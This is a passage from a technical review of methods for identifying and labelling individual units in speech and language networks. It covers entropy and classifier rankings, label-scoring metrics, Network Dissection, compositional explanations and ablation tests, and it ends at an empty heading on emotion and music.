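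The paper says the reason for this requirement isn't clear, and tests three alternatives. The first accepts a unit that passes in any one sound cluster, the second ignores the sound clusters, and the third is the same as the second but only accepts units that are active in every sound cluster. When the paper pruned the network and protected only the selected units, the original rule worked best on three of four tasks. The first two alternatives selected more units, and the third selected too few in the middle layers. This is a reasonable way to choose a rule for pruning, but it doesn't show that the rule finds the units that respond to speakers, because a rule can do well just by selecting a convenient number of units.

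### Ranking units by entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for the units of a language model that respond to particular languages. They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia in each language through the model and calculated $p_k$, the fraction of tokens in language $k$ for which a unit's activation is above zero. They then divided these fractions by their sum and calculated the entropy of the resulting shares, which they call the language activation probability entropy. The formula is Sim's without the division by the logarithm of the number of classes. But each $p_k$ is an average within one language, so having more text doesn't give a language a larger share.

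They take the 1 per cent of units with the lowest entropy, and count a unit as specific to a language only if its $p_k$ is in the top 5 per cent of all the activation probabilities in the model. Without this second test, a unit active on 0.6 per cent of French tokens and 0.06 per cent of other tokens would rank equal to one active on 60 and 6 per cent.

Unlike the procedure for property neurons, this method keeps units that respond to several groups. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a unit shared between languages still counts as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. It can even rank as more specific than a unit that responds mainly to one language. Among seven languages, a unit active on 60 per cent of French and Spanish tokens and 3 per cent of tokens in the other languages has an entropy of 1.14. A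 unit active on 60 per cent of French tokens and 6 per cent of tokens in the other languages has a higher entropy, 1.33.

Tang and colleagues found around 23,000 language-specific units among the roughly 2.29 million in the largest version of LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. Some units belong to more than one language, so the counts for each language add up to 34,527, an average of about one and a half languages per unit. Chinese and Japanese had about a quarter of their units in common, perhaps because they share characters. The second layer had about 7,000 language-specific units, most of the middle layers had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each.

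English had only 836 units, while each of the other six languages had about 5,000 or 6,000. Tang and colleagues speculate that the model needs fewer specific units for English because English dominates its training data. Alternatively, the units it uses for English may also be active on other languages, which would raise their entropy and exclude them.

### Lists that can't come back empty

The total of 23,000 follows from the entropy cut-off, which always selects the lowest 1 per cent of the 2.29 million units, whether they respond to one language or barely distinguish between any. The activity threshold is also relative, because some probabilities will always be in the top 5 per cent. In principle no unit might meet both conditions, but a study that first removes the less active units and then takes the lowest entropies among the rest will always find some.

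The researcher also chooses the cut-off. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) varies it from 1 to 5 per cent, which changes the number of "language neurons" up to fivefold. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) calls the method "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs several languages to compare, and that with only one there is no absolute threshold for calling a unit language-related.

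In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticise work on single neurons for relying on intuition without making claims that could be false. The claim "This model has language-specific units" could be false if it means that some units have very low entropy, but not if it means only that some units have lower entropy than the rest.

A network with random weights is a useful comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment that found "activity" related to human emotions in scans of a dead salmon's brain, because the researchers deliberately hadn't corrected for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. Some of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe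 could predict this with some success. Correcting for the number of tests removes correlations like these, but not effects that are well above chance and no larger than in a random network.

To apply this to entropy, researchers could find the entropy value that 1 per cent of units in the trained network fall below, then measure what share of units fall below it in a random network of the same design. If that share is also close to 1 per cent, training has not made the lowest-entropy units any more specific.

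### The audio version

Kawamura and colleagues applied the entropy method to two audio networks with the same design. One was self-supervised, and the other learned from labelled sounds. Neither had been trained on the classes in question. Their method has three filters:

1. Remove the 5 per cent of units that are least active.
2. Keep the units with the lowest entropy: 2 per cent for two collections of everyday sounds with about 50 classes each, and 1 per cent for everything else.
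3. Count a unit for a class if its probability of being active on that class is in the top 5 per cent.

They then measured coverage, the share of classes that have at least one unit. Across eight collections, it averaged 100 per cent (rounded) in the self-supervised network and 87 per cent in the supervised one. The largest gap was on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrities' voices sorted by gender and 35 nationalities, where the figures were 100 and 49 per cent. The self-supervised network also had more units per class, with 102 on average against 55. (The supervised network's coverage of 75 per cent on ten musical genres is puzzling, because it would mean seven and a half genres.)

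Some units will always pass the percentile cut-offs, but a class may still get none, so coverage is informative. Kawamura and colleagues conclude that self-supervised training produces class-specific units for nearly all classes, which probably helps the network generalise. However, the second filter keeps the same number of units in both networks. Each has 12 layers of 3,072 units, or 36,864 in all, so a 1 per cent cut-off leaves at most 369.

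In a collection with six languages, the self-supervised network had an average of 199 units per language, or about 1,195 in total. If there are only 369 different units, the average unit must count for at least three of the six languages, so it is not very specific. The supervised network had 107 units per language, which could come from units that count for fewer than two languages on average. High coverage may therefore mean that the self-supervised network's units are broader, since a class is less likely to end up without units when each unit counts for many classes.

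The VoxCeleb1 classes are also small. Kawamura and colleagues used 1,500 clips, or about 21 per class if all 70 combinations of gender and nationality occur, and rare nationalities will have fewer. A unit that is active on half of all clips has a one in eight chance of being active on every clip in a class of three. Small classes therefore make 100 per cent coverage less impressive, though they can't easily explain the gap between the two networks, which received the same clips.

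Kawamura and colleagues also studied which classes share units, dividing the number of units that two classes have in common by the number that belong to at least one of them. In their most convincing result, the self-supervised network's units for women in VoxCeleb1 mainly overlapped with those for women in a collection of acted emotional speech, and the same was true for men. Two random selections of 369 units from the whole network would have only about four in common. The supervised network had almost no such overlap, although both networks had shared units for very low and very high musical notes.

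Overlap within one collection is harder to interpret. If two languages each had 199 units drawn at random from the same 369, their overlap ratio would be 0.37 by chance, and the paper gives no such baseline. It reports more sharing between German and English, and among French, Italian, Spanish and Russian. It relates this to language families, but Russian isn't a Romance language. Anger and happiness shared more units than most pairs of emotions did, perhaps because both are agitated states, while fear was grouped with sadness and neutral speech. Coughs in one collection shared more units with dogs in the other than with coughs in the other.

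### Ranking units with a classifier

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, selected units by training a linear classifier to predict an attribute from all the activations together. If $h_i$ is the list of activations for example $i$ and $l_i$ is its label, training finds weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid h_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

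The first term rewards correct predictions, the second pushes many weights to zero, and the third spreads weight among units that behave alike. Units whose weights have larger absolute values rank higher.

Ranking units by their classifier weights can find units that work only in combination, but a large weight doesn't imply that a unit is sensitive to the attribute. Suppose unit A's activation is $s + n$, where $s$ depends on whether the sound is /s/ and $n$ is background noise, and unit B's activation is $n$ alone. The best classifier subtracts B from A, so it gives both units weights of equal magnitude. B would rank as one of the best /s/ units even though its activation has no relation to /s/.

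To test the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues set all but 10 per cent of the activations to zero and ran the classifier again. On English parts of speech in a translation model, it was 69.8 per cent correct with the top-ranked units and 15.8 per cent with the bottom-ranked ones. This is partly circular, because the bottom units are the ones to which this classifier gave tiny weights. When they trained a new classifier on each set, the bottom units reached 80.6 per cent and the top ones 89.1. Much of the information was therefore available from units that the ranking placed last. (Guessing each word's most common part of speech was right 91.6 per cent of the time, so all these figures may owe a lot to recognising words.)

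Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2023), in *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, applied the same ranking to four speech networks. They kept 20 per cent of the units each time, without retraining the classifier:

| Network and attribute | All units | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic dialect network, gender | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 53.4 |
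| Speaker recognition network, gender | 96.8 | 97.6 | 87.1 | 58.7 |
| Small self-supervised network, gender | 99.2 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 77.1 |
| Arabic dialect network, dialect | 55.6 | 52.8 | 34.0 | 22.3 |

In two of the networks, a random fifth of the units worked about as well for classifying gender as the top fifth. Many different sets of units would therefore work in such a network, so it makes little sense to call one of them "the gender units". Selection is more useful for dialect, because in the network trained to recognise it, the top units did much better than random ones. Chowdhury and colleagues also trained classifiers on randomly initialised features. For gender, these classifiers were up to 68 per cent correct, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common gender.

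Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that such tests confuse the quality of a ranking with the quality of the classifier. They separated the two by combining different rankings with different classifiers. Besides the linear classifier, they used a Gaussian one, which assumes that activations follow bell-shaped distributions and picks units one at a time. Their own ranking uses no classifier and instead adds up the differences between a unit's mean activations for different values of the attribute, much as a sensitivity score does. They also tried random rankings and the reverse of each ranking.

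They tested grammatical attributes such as tense and gender in multilingual BERT, in 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In nearly half, as expected, the units ranked best did better than random ones, and random ones did better than those ranked worst. In the others, one classifier did better with random or even reversed rankings than the other did with the units it ranked best. The Gaussian classifier often did better by memorising words, and sometimes failed because the activations weren't bell-shaped. For small sets of units, the linear classifier was more accurate with the Gaussian classifier's ranking than with its own. A fair comparison therefore has to test every ranking with the same classifier, and preferably repeat the test with others.

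Their other objection is that even a perfect ranking of this kind may select units the network does not use, because a classifier may be able to read an attribute from such units. When Antverg and Belinkov altered the selected units to change a word's tense or gender, their simple ranking by differences in means was usually the most effective, although it had been mediocre in the classifier tests. It also tended to pick units that affected other properties of the word.

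## Checking whether a unit's label is right

Listing a unit as a "/t/ unit" implies that it detects /t/. This is wrong if the unit fires on many other sounds or fails to fire on many examples of /t/. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, test for both errors by measuring how well the label predicts when the unit fires. For a /t/ unit, the prediction uses only whether each frame is a /t/.

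### Precision, recall and overlap

A unit "fires" on a frame if its activation is above a chosen threshold. Let $F$ be the set of frames on which the unit fires and $L$ the set of frames with the label. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the firing as the truth and the label as the prediction, which gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F\cap L|}{|L|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F\cap L|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|F\cap L|}{|F\cup L|}$$

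Precision is the share of labelled frames on which the unit fires, and recall is the share of the unit's firing that falls on labelled frames. Intersection over union (IoU), or overlap for short, is high only if both are high.

Suppose a unit fires on 400 of 10,000 frames, all of them voiceless stops (/p/, /t/ and /k/). It fires on every /t/.

| Label | Frames with the label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
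|---|---|---|---|---|
| /t/ | 200 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Voiceless stop | 500 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Consonant | 5,000 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |

The label "/t/" is too narrow because it covers only half of the unit's firing. "Consonant" covers all of it, but the unit doesn't fire on 92 per cent of consonant frames. "Voiceless stop" is the best of the three labels, although the unit doesn't fire on 100 of the voiceless stop frames.

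Many papers treat the label as the truth and the unit as the predictor, which swaps precision and recall but leaves the overlap unchanged. For example, the "precision" that Gale and colleagues calculated from each unit's top 60 images is recall by the definitions above.

### Scores that can't detect a bad label

A useful score for how well a label fits a unit should drop when the label is made worse. Oikarinen and colleagues check this with two tests that start from a unit's correct label. The missing labels test makes the label too narrow by removing it from a random half of the inputs that have it. The extra labels test makes it too broad by adding it to random inputs until it is twice as common. They applied both tests to 18 scores, using units from image and language networks as well as simulated units that match their labels perfectly. A score passes if it drops by more than 0.001, on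 a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of units in every test.

| Score | Real units with a drop, missing labels | Real units with a drop, extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
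| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

The other scores that pass are cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and F1. F1 combines precision and recall, and it always ranks labels in the same order as overlap does. When Oikarinen and colleagues used real broader categories instead of random additions in the extra labels test, the results were almost identical.

Most of the failures occur because units fire rarely. Accuracy is the share of frames on which the label correctly predicts whether the unit fires. In the example above, a label that applied to no frames would be 96 per cent accurate. AUC has a similar problem. If a unit fires on ten of 10,000 frames and its label is perfect, doubling the number of labelled frames wrongly labels ten of the 9,990 on which the unit doesn't fire. The AUC drops only from 1 to 0.9995, while the overlap drops from 1 to 0.5. The difference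 in mean activation, which resembles several of the selectivity scores, doesn't reliably show whether a label is too narrow, because the mean over the labelled frames can stay high even when the label misses half of the relevant frames.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the scores on units with known labels, such as those in a classifier's output layer, and measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation reached 0.88 out of 1, overlap 0.81 and recall 0.67. Correlation may do better than overlap because it uses the activations themselves and needs no threshold for firing. Cosine similarity reached 0.87, but adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes it, which makes it risky for comparing units. For a speech unit, it seems sensible to rank labels by correlation and also report precision and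 recall, which show whether a poor label is too broad or too narrow.

### Network Dissection and the list of labels

The best available label can still be a poor one if the list of labels is too short. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tried to solve this for image networks by assembling Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. Their procedure compares every unit with 1,197 concepts:

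1. Run the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 per cent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Calculate the overlap between the marked pixels and those of each concept, across the whole collection.
5. Label the unit with the highest-scoring concept, provided that its overlap is above 0.04.

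An overlap of 0.04 is low. If the unit and the concept cover the same number of pixels, they need to share only about 8 per cent of them, so a unit can get the label "lamp" when most of its strong activations are on something else. This overlap is still well above chance, since two random sets that each cover 0.5 per cent of the pixels would have an overlap of about 0.0025. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off altered the number of labelled units but not the ranking of networks, so the cut-off matters less for comparing networks than for interpreting one unit.

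The activation threshold also affects which label a unit gets. Suppose we count only the strongest 0.5 per cent of activations in the speech example, which is 50 frames, and that 30 of these are /t/ and 20 are other voiceless stops. The overlap is 30/220, or 0.14, for "/t/" and 50/500, or 0.10, for "voiceless stop". The unit would get the narrower label even though it responds to all three stops.

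Bau and colleagues acknowledge that Broden doesn't cover every concept. They also asked people to judge the labels for a scene classifier. In the first convolutional layer, where the units respond to simple patterns that Broden often has no name for, people accepted 37 per cent of the labels, compared with 82 per cent of labels written by other people. In the fifth layer, the figures were 71 and 91 per cent. (These figures cover only units that people could interpret consistently.)

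### Combining labels, and the cost of flexibility

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extends the list by joining its labels with AND, OR and NOT. For instance, the method could build "voiceless AND stop" from a list containing only "voiceless" and "stop". It uses a beam search, which takes the best single labels, joins each to every other label, keeps the ten combinations with the highest overlap and repeats. For the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, the average overlap rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels.

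Some of the formulas clearly describe a unit better than a single label does. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05, but the unit's ten-part formula covers pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and several other sports grounds, with an overlap of 0.17. Another unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and Mu and Andreas inferred from it that the unit responds to vertical rails, a concept Broden lacks. They inspected 128 units and judged that 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things.

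However, a longer formula can fit better merely because it is more flexible. Let $I$ be the number of frames in the intersection of firing and label, and $U$ the number in their union. Adding another sound with OR, where the unit fires on $t$ of that sound's $n$ frames, raises the overlap whenever

$$\frac{t}{n-t} > \frac{I}{U}$$

If the overlap is 0.05, the unit needs to fire on only about 5 per cent of the new sound's frames for the addition to look like an improvement.

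A longer formula will seem to describe a unit better even if the unit fires at random. If 10,000 frames are divided equally among 40 phones and a unit fires on a random 5 per cent of the frames, the best single phone will typically have an overlap of about 0.03, and the best ten joined by OR about 0.06. Testing the same formulas on new recordings lowers these figures to about 0.02 and 0.04, but the longer formula still scores more than twice as high because it covers more frames. Researchers should use new recordings, as Oikarinen and colleagues recommend, but they also need to shuffle the phone labels and rerun the whole search to see how high a formula of the same length scores by chance.

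This problem occurs in practice. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's activations into five ranges and searched for the best three-part formula for each range. In untrained networks, the search always returned formulas such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", which apply to almost any picture. In a trained network, 93 per cent of the formulas for the lowest range were of this kind. Yet formulas for the lowest range had the largest average overlap, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest range. Ranking formulas by overlap alone would therefore put the least informative ones first.

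Mu and Andreas found a similar case in a network that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. One unit's formula requires the first sentence to contain a noun and the second not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". The formula's overlap with the unit was 0.586, far higher than for any of the scene classifier's examples, but they described the unit's function as unclear. The formula is probably true of most sentence pairs, and even a label that was true of every pair would have an overlap of 0.6 with any unit that fires on 60 per cent of them.

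A beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards labels that score poorly by themselves. Suppose the list contains "/t/", "stop" (1,000 frames) and "voiceless" (2,000 frames), which have overlaps of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 with the unit in the speech example. A search that kept only the best label at each step would start from "/t/" and never get above 0.5, although "voiceless AND stop" has an overlap of 0.8. Keeping ten candidates makes this less likely. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, devised a search that always finds the formula with the highest overlap, in a time comparable to that of an exhaustive beam search. They found that 10 to 40 per cent of the earlier beam-search formulas for image networks were not the best when labels could apply to the same pixels. Phonetic features such as voicing and manner likewise apply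 to the same frames. The formula with the highest overlap is still only the best fit to the data, so it needs the comparison with shuffled labels at least as much as a beam-search formula does.

The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticises Mu and Andreas for not validating that their formulas are faithful to the network. Mu and Andreas did, however, insert words or pieces of images that the formulas picked out to check whether the network's predictions changed as expected, and they report that users can change predictions this way. This is stronger evidence than overlap, because they did not use the altered inputs to choose the formulas.

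### Gender or pitch?

A label can have high precision and recall but still name the wrong attribute, if the wrong and right attributes usually occur together. For example, the units that Lin and colleagues listed under both gender and pitch could be responding to either attribute.

The unusual cases can separate the two. Suppose that 90 per cent of women's frames and 20 per cent of men's are high-pitched, and that two units fire on the following shares of frames:

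| Frames | Pitch unit | Gender unit |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 55% | 55% |
| All men | 20% | 20% |
| High-pitched women | 60% | 55% |
| Low-pitched women | 10% | 55% |
| High-pitched men | 60% | 20% |
| Low-pitched men | 10% | 20% |

Comparing all women with all men gives the same result for both units, which differ only in their response to low-pitched female speech and high-pitched male speech. Using Lin and colleagues' limits, a researcher could compare women's frames below 129 Hz with men's frames above 180 Hz. These frames will be scarce, so they should come from many speakers, with the same mix of phones in each group. Otherwise the result could reflect the unit's response to one unusual voice or to the vowels that people tend to emphasise.

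Even a unit that passes this test may not respond to gender itself. Women also have shorter vocal tracts on average, which raises the resonances of their vowels, and the comparison doesn't separate gender from resonance. Software that changes a recording's pitch without changing its resonances, or the reverse, would help separate them, as long as the change doesn't introduce sounds the unit responds to.

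An object's surroundings can mislead in the same way as a correlated attribute. La Rosa and colleagues give the example of a unit that appears to recognise planes but may need the sky behind them. They test for this by hiding everything except the labelled part of the image and measuring how similar the unit's activations remain. For the strongest activations, the average cosine similarity was 0.62 with single labels and 0.57 with three-part formulas, where 1 would mean no change in their pattern. The surroundings therefore seem to matter, although some of the change may occur because a plane on a blank background is an unusual image. For a /t/ unit, the equivalent test would replace the neighbouring sounds with silence or different phones.

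### Labels based on the strongest activations

People often label a unit by examining the ten or twenty inputs that activate it most. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. In the speech example, raters who heard the frames that most activate the unit, all voiceless stops, would agree that "consonant" described every one, but they would not hear the 4,600 consonant frames on which the unit doesn't fire.

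*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same criticism of earlier studies that asked people to rate labels, and instead measures the correlation between label and activation across all inputs. Rating every input takes a lot of work, so some studies of language models use a mixture in which half the examples have very strong activations and half are random. Correlation fails the extra labels test on such a mixture, though it otherwise passes both tests above.

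The speech example shows why. Suppose the sample contains 25 of the strongest frames and 25 random ones. On average, the random frames include one on which the unit fires, and 12 or 13 consonants. The whole sample then has about 26 frames on which the unit fires and 37 or 38 consonants, so the overlap for "consonant" appears to be about 0.69 instead of 0.08. If half of the strongest frames are /t/, the overlap for "/t/" stays at about 0.5, and "consonant" wrongly becomes the better label. Weighting each frame by the number of frames it represents in the full recordings would correct this.

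A unit's strong and moderate activations can also need different labels. In La Rosa and colleagues' scene classifier, one unit responded to streets, in more specific settings as its activation increased. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. By the researchers' count, which they call subjective, only about 15 per cent of 128 units responded to related things in every range. A label based on the top 0.5 per cent of activations would be incomplete for most of the others.

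Generating an artificial input to maximise a unit's activation can still suggest the wrong label. Leavitt and Morcos describe a hypothetical unit that responds to random noise. Its "optimal" image may be a plain grey square, even though the images that activate it in practice look like television static. A better approach is to examine examples from several activation levels, including zero, and then score the proposed label on a separate random sample.

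### Labels that change with the recordings

A label can pass all these tests on one collection of text and fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used four collections totaling 624,712 sentences: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and novels. In each collection, they looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 units in BERT's last layer. For unit 221, the top Quora sentences asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in one Wikipedia set began with dates and described historical events, and those in the novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

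Two people independently found patterns in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for units, compared with 14 per cent of random sets. But a unit's pattern often changed from one collection to another, with an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit. Each would have made a convincing label if the researchers had used only one collection. The top sentences for random combinations of units had patterns just as often, so an obvious pattern is weak evidence that a unit has a special role.

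Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion largely to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. Sentences on similar subjects have similar activations, so the few that activate a unit most are likely to be close together and share a subject. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the most extreme sentences in each have different subjects. A unit's top sentences can therefore show a clear pattern in every collection even if the unit doesn't respond to the same thing in all of them.

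Some associations did hold more generally. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word's frequency steadily rose or fell from group to group. It did so for 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs within a single collection, and in the same direction in all four collections for only about 1.6 per cent. That share is small, but if the groups were in random order, a pair would have about a one in 100 million chance of such agreement. These results are a reason to test a label on several collections before accepting it, but not a reason to assume that no unit has a stable label.

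A single large, varied collection is a partial substitute. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may escape the illusion because its top examples for each unit come from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixture of text collections. It also studies units that help predict one particular next word, which may behave more consistently than other units. But two parts is a weak requirement, and top examples from a mixture still leave out the parts where the unit activates only moderately.

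For speech, a researcher could choose a unit's label using TIMIT, then calculate precision and recall separately on conversation, noisy speech, another language and recordings without speech. A unit labelled "voiceless stop" might keep its high precision on conversation but also fire on clicks and slammed doors. Its precision would then drop on the recordings without speech, and "sudden burst of noise" would be a better label to test next.

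## Removing units to test whether they matter

A unit can have an accurate label and still make no difference to the output. The usual way to test whether a network uses a unit is ablation, which means switching the unit off and measuring how the output changes. Neuroscientists used ablation on brain tissue first, as Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. In an artificial network it takes one line of code, but the result depends on what replaces the activation, how many units are removed, and which accuracy the researcher measures.

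### How to switch a unit off

A unit affects the next layer only through the weighted sums to which it contributes. If we replace the activation $h_j$ of unit $j$ with a fixed value $c$, the sum entering unit $k$ changes by

$$\Delta z_k = w_{jk}\,(c - h_j)$$

Most studies use $c = 0$. This suits ReLU units, which are at zero on many inputs, but it can mislead for sigmoid units. A sigmoid unit that stays at 0.9 on every frame carries no information, and setting it to its mean changes nothing. But setting it to zero shifts every sum it contributes to by $-0.9\,w_{jk}$, which may greatly harm the network's performance.

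Morcos and colleagues found that, in convolutional networks with ReLU units, replacing a unit's output with its mean did more damage than replacing it with zero. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that means did slightly less damage in a few cases. A possible reason for the greater damage is that the mean may be a value the unit never takes. A ReLU unit that gives 2.0 on 5 per cent of inputs and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.1. Setting it to zero changes nothing on 95 per cent of inputs, while setting it to 0.1 slightly changes its output on those inputs too, and such changes could add up across hundreds of units. Running both versions takes little compute, and a result that appears in only one of them is doubtful.

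The simplest experiment removes one unit at a time. Cumulative ablation removes more and more units and plots accuracy against the number removed. Amjad and colleagues run cumulative ablation from the highest-scoring unit down, from the lowest up, and in random order. If the score identifies important units, accuracy should fall fastest when the highest-scoring units are removed first and slowest when the lowest-scoring units are removed first.

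Random sets are a fair control only if they have the same number of units in the same layers as the selected set. Even then, the comparison may be too easy to pass, because many selection methods favour active units, and switching off a unit that is nearly always at zero does almost nothing. A better control uses equally active units, or units that the same method selected for a different attribute value. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) includes a similar control, an equally large set of the units that respond most to audio, along with five random sets. With five random sets, the lowest p-value a permutation test can give is 1/6, so a single comparison would need at least 19 sets to reach 0.05.

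Removing units can badly damage recognition of one class while barely changing overall accuracy, so the damage to each class is worth measuring separately. If a network had to recognise 40 equally common phones, missing every /s/ would lower its overall accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one unit changes nothing | The network can manage without the unit | Whether the network normally uses it, since other units may cover for it |
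| Accuracy on /s/ falls far more than on other phones, and more than with control sets | The network uses the units to recognise /s/ | Whether the units respond to /s/ or to any hiss |
| Accuracy falls on everything | Later layers depend on the units, or can't cope with the replacement value | Which attribute the units respond to |
| Accuracy falls but recovers with retraining | The remaining units can learn the task | How the original network did it |
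| The network still works with only the selected units | The selected units are enough | Whether another set of the same size would also be enough |

Meyes and colleagues removed filters from single layers of VGG-19, a large image classifier. A single round of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even with up to 80 per cent of a layer's filters removed. A network that performs well after pruning and retraining may therefore have relied heavily on the removed units.

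### Removing insensitive units from a speech recogniser

Sim ranked the units of his acoustic model by normalised entropy and removed them in steps of 10 per cent, starting with the highest. He could remove about 40 per cent of the 14,336 units without severely reducing the share of frames that the network classified correctly. He also cites his earlier study with Mantena, in which retraining raised the figure to 60 per cent.

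Sim takes this to mean that units with no preference among phones contribute little to the classification. But he describes no comparison with removing random units, and large networks can often lose many units of any kind with little harm. He also doesn't report removing the *lowest*-entropy units first, which should greatly reduce accuracy if he is right.

Many of the first units removed came from the fifth hidden layer, and many came from the sixth and seventh as pruning continued. If these layers simply have more units than they need, removing randomly chosen units, with the same number taken from each layer as before, might work equally well.

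A unit with an entropy of 1 could also respond equally to all phones on average but still vary with the type of background noise, which might help the network recognise speech in that noise. Measuring accuracy separately in each of Aurora 4's seven noise conditions would show whether removing these units reduces accuracy more in some conditions than in others.

### Erasing male and female units

Lin and colleagues took a version of MelHuBERT with further training to identify speakers. They found the units specific to men and to women, then set the value vectors of one group to zero, which has the same effect as setting the units' activations to zero. The error rate in identifying speakers rose as follows:

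| Units erased | Rise for men (points) | Rise for women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 22.43 | 2.24 |
| Female | 4.10 | 18.58 |

This is some of the best evidence in speech that selected units matter. The paper reports no control that erases random units, but the two sets serve as controls for each other. Erasing each set mainly harmed identification of its own group. If erasure only caused general damage, or if women were harder to identify, erasing either set would have harmed identification of the same group more.

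The paper's introduction makes the stronger claim that the model fails to identify female speakers after the erasure. This seems overstated, because a rise of 18.58 points would mean complete failure only if the model had identified few women to begin with.

The result also doesn't show whether the units respond to gender, pitch or resonance, since removing units for any of these would mainly reduce accuracy for one group. The task was to identify the speaker, so it would help to know which speakers the model's wrong answers pointed to. If women began to be misidentified as men, the model had probably lost information about gender or something closely related. If they were misidentified as other women, the "female" units had probably helped to distinguish between women, which gender alone can't do.

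### Keeping the selected units and removing the rest

Lin and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment on the self-supervised MelHuBERT. They removed about 80 per cent of the units in its feed-forward layers but kept the property neurons for phones, gender and pitch, then continued the original training on 960 hours of speech. For the baseline network, they instead kept the units with the largest weights, a standard pruning method. The network that kept its property neurons did better than the baseline at phone recognition, speaker identification and reconstructing pitch.

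*Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* gives figures for a similar comparison. "Cluster units" are the units that the paper's method selects using clusters of sounds and voices. The gradual and one-step columns are not comparable with each other because the two kinds of pruning leave different numbers of units. Gradual pruning alternates with further training until 512 of the 3,072 units in each layer remain, while one-step pruning leaves an average of 867 in MelHuBERT and 780 in wav2vec 2.0.

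| Speaker identification (% correct) | MelHuBERT, gradual | MelHuBERT, one step | wav2vec 2.0, gradual | wav2vec 2.0, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 63.96 | 63.96 | 75.18 | 75.18 |
| Keep the largest weights | 51.04 | 54.08 | 57.41 | 63.42 |
| Protect property neurons | 54.10 | 58.27 | 57.35 | 66.05 |
| Protect cluster units | 52.66 | 62.96 | 58.34 | 70.67 |

Protecting units helped most in one-step pruning. In gradual pruning the gains were small, and protecting the property neurons in wav2vec 2.0 gave no gain, possibly because further training lets the network recover from a poor choice of units.

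It is less clear that the protected units helped because of what they respond to. In MelHuBERT with gradual pruning, protecting only the sound units gave 49.86 per cent on speaker identification and protecting only the voice units gave 48.84 per cent, both worse than the 51.04 per cent from protecting nothing. Protecting the sound units gave the slightly better result of the two, even though the task was to identify speakers. The paper reports no variation between repeated runs, so differences of one or two points may mean little.

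The distribution of the selected units across layers might also explain the one-step pruning results. The units are spread unevenly, so protecting them also changes how many units each layer keeps. Protecting randomly selected units, with the same number in each layer, would separate the effect of this distribution from the effect of the units themselves.

Accuracy after pruning is also an imperfect measure of what the original network represented. One-step pruning that protected the cluster units raised MelHuBERT's accuracy at recognising a speaker's intent from 72.24 to 82.64 per cent, which the paper attributes to mild overfitting in the full model. Since removing most of the units can't have added information about intent, it must have made the existing information easier for a classifier to learn from.

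### Emotion and music

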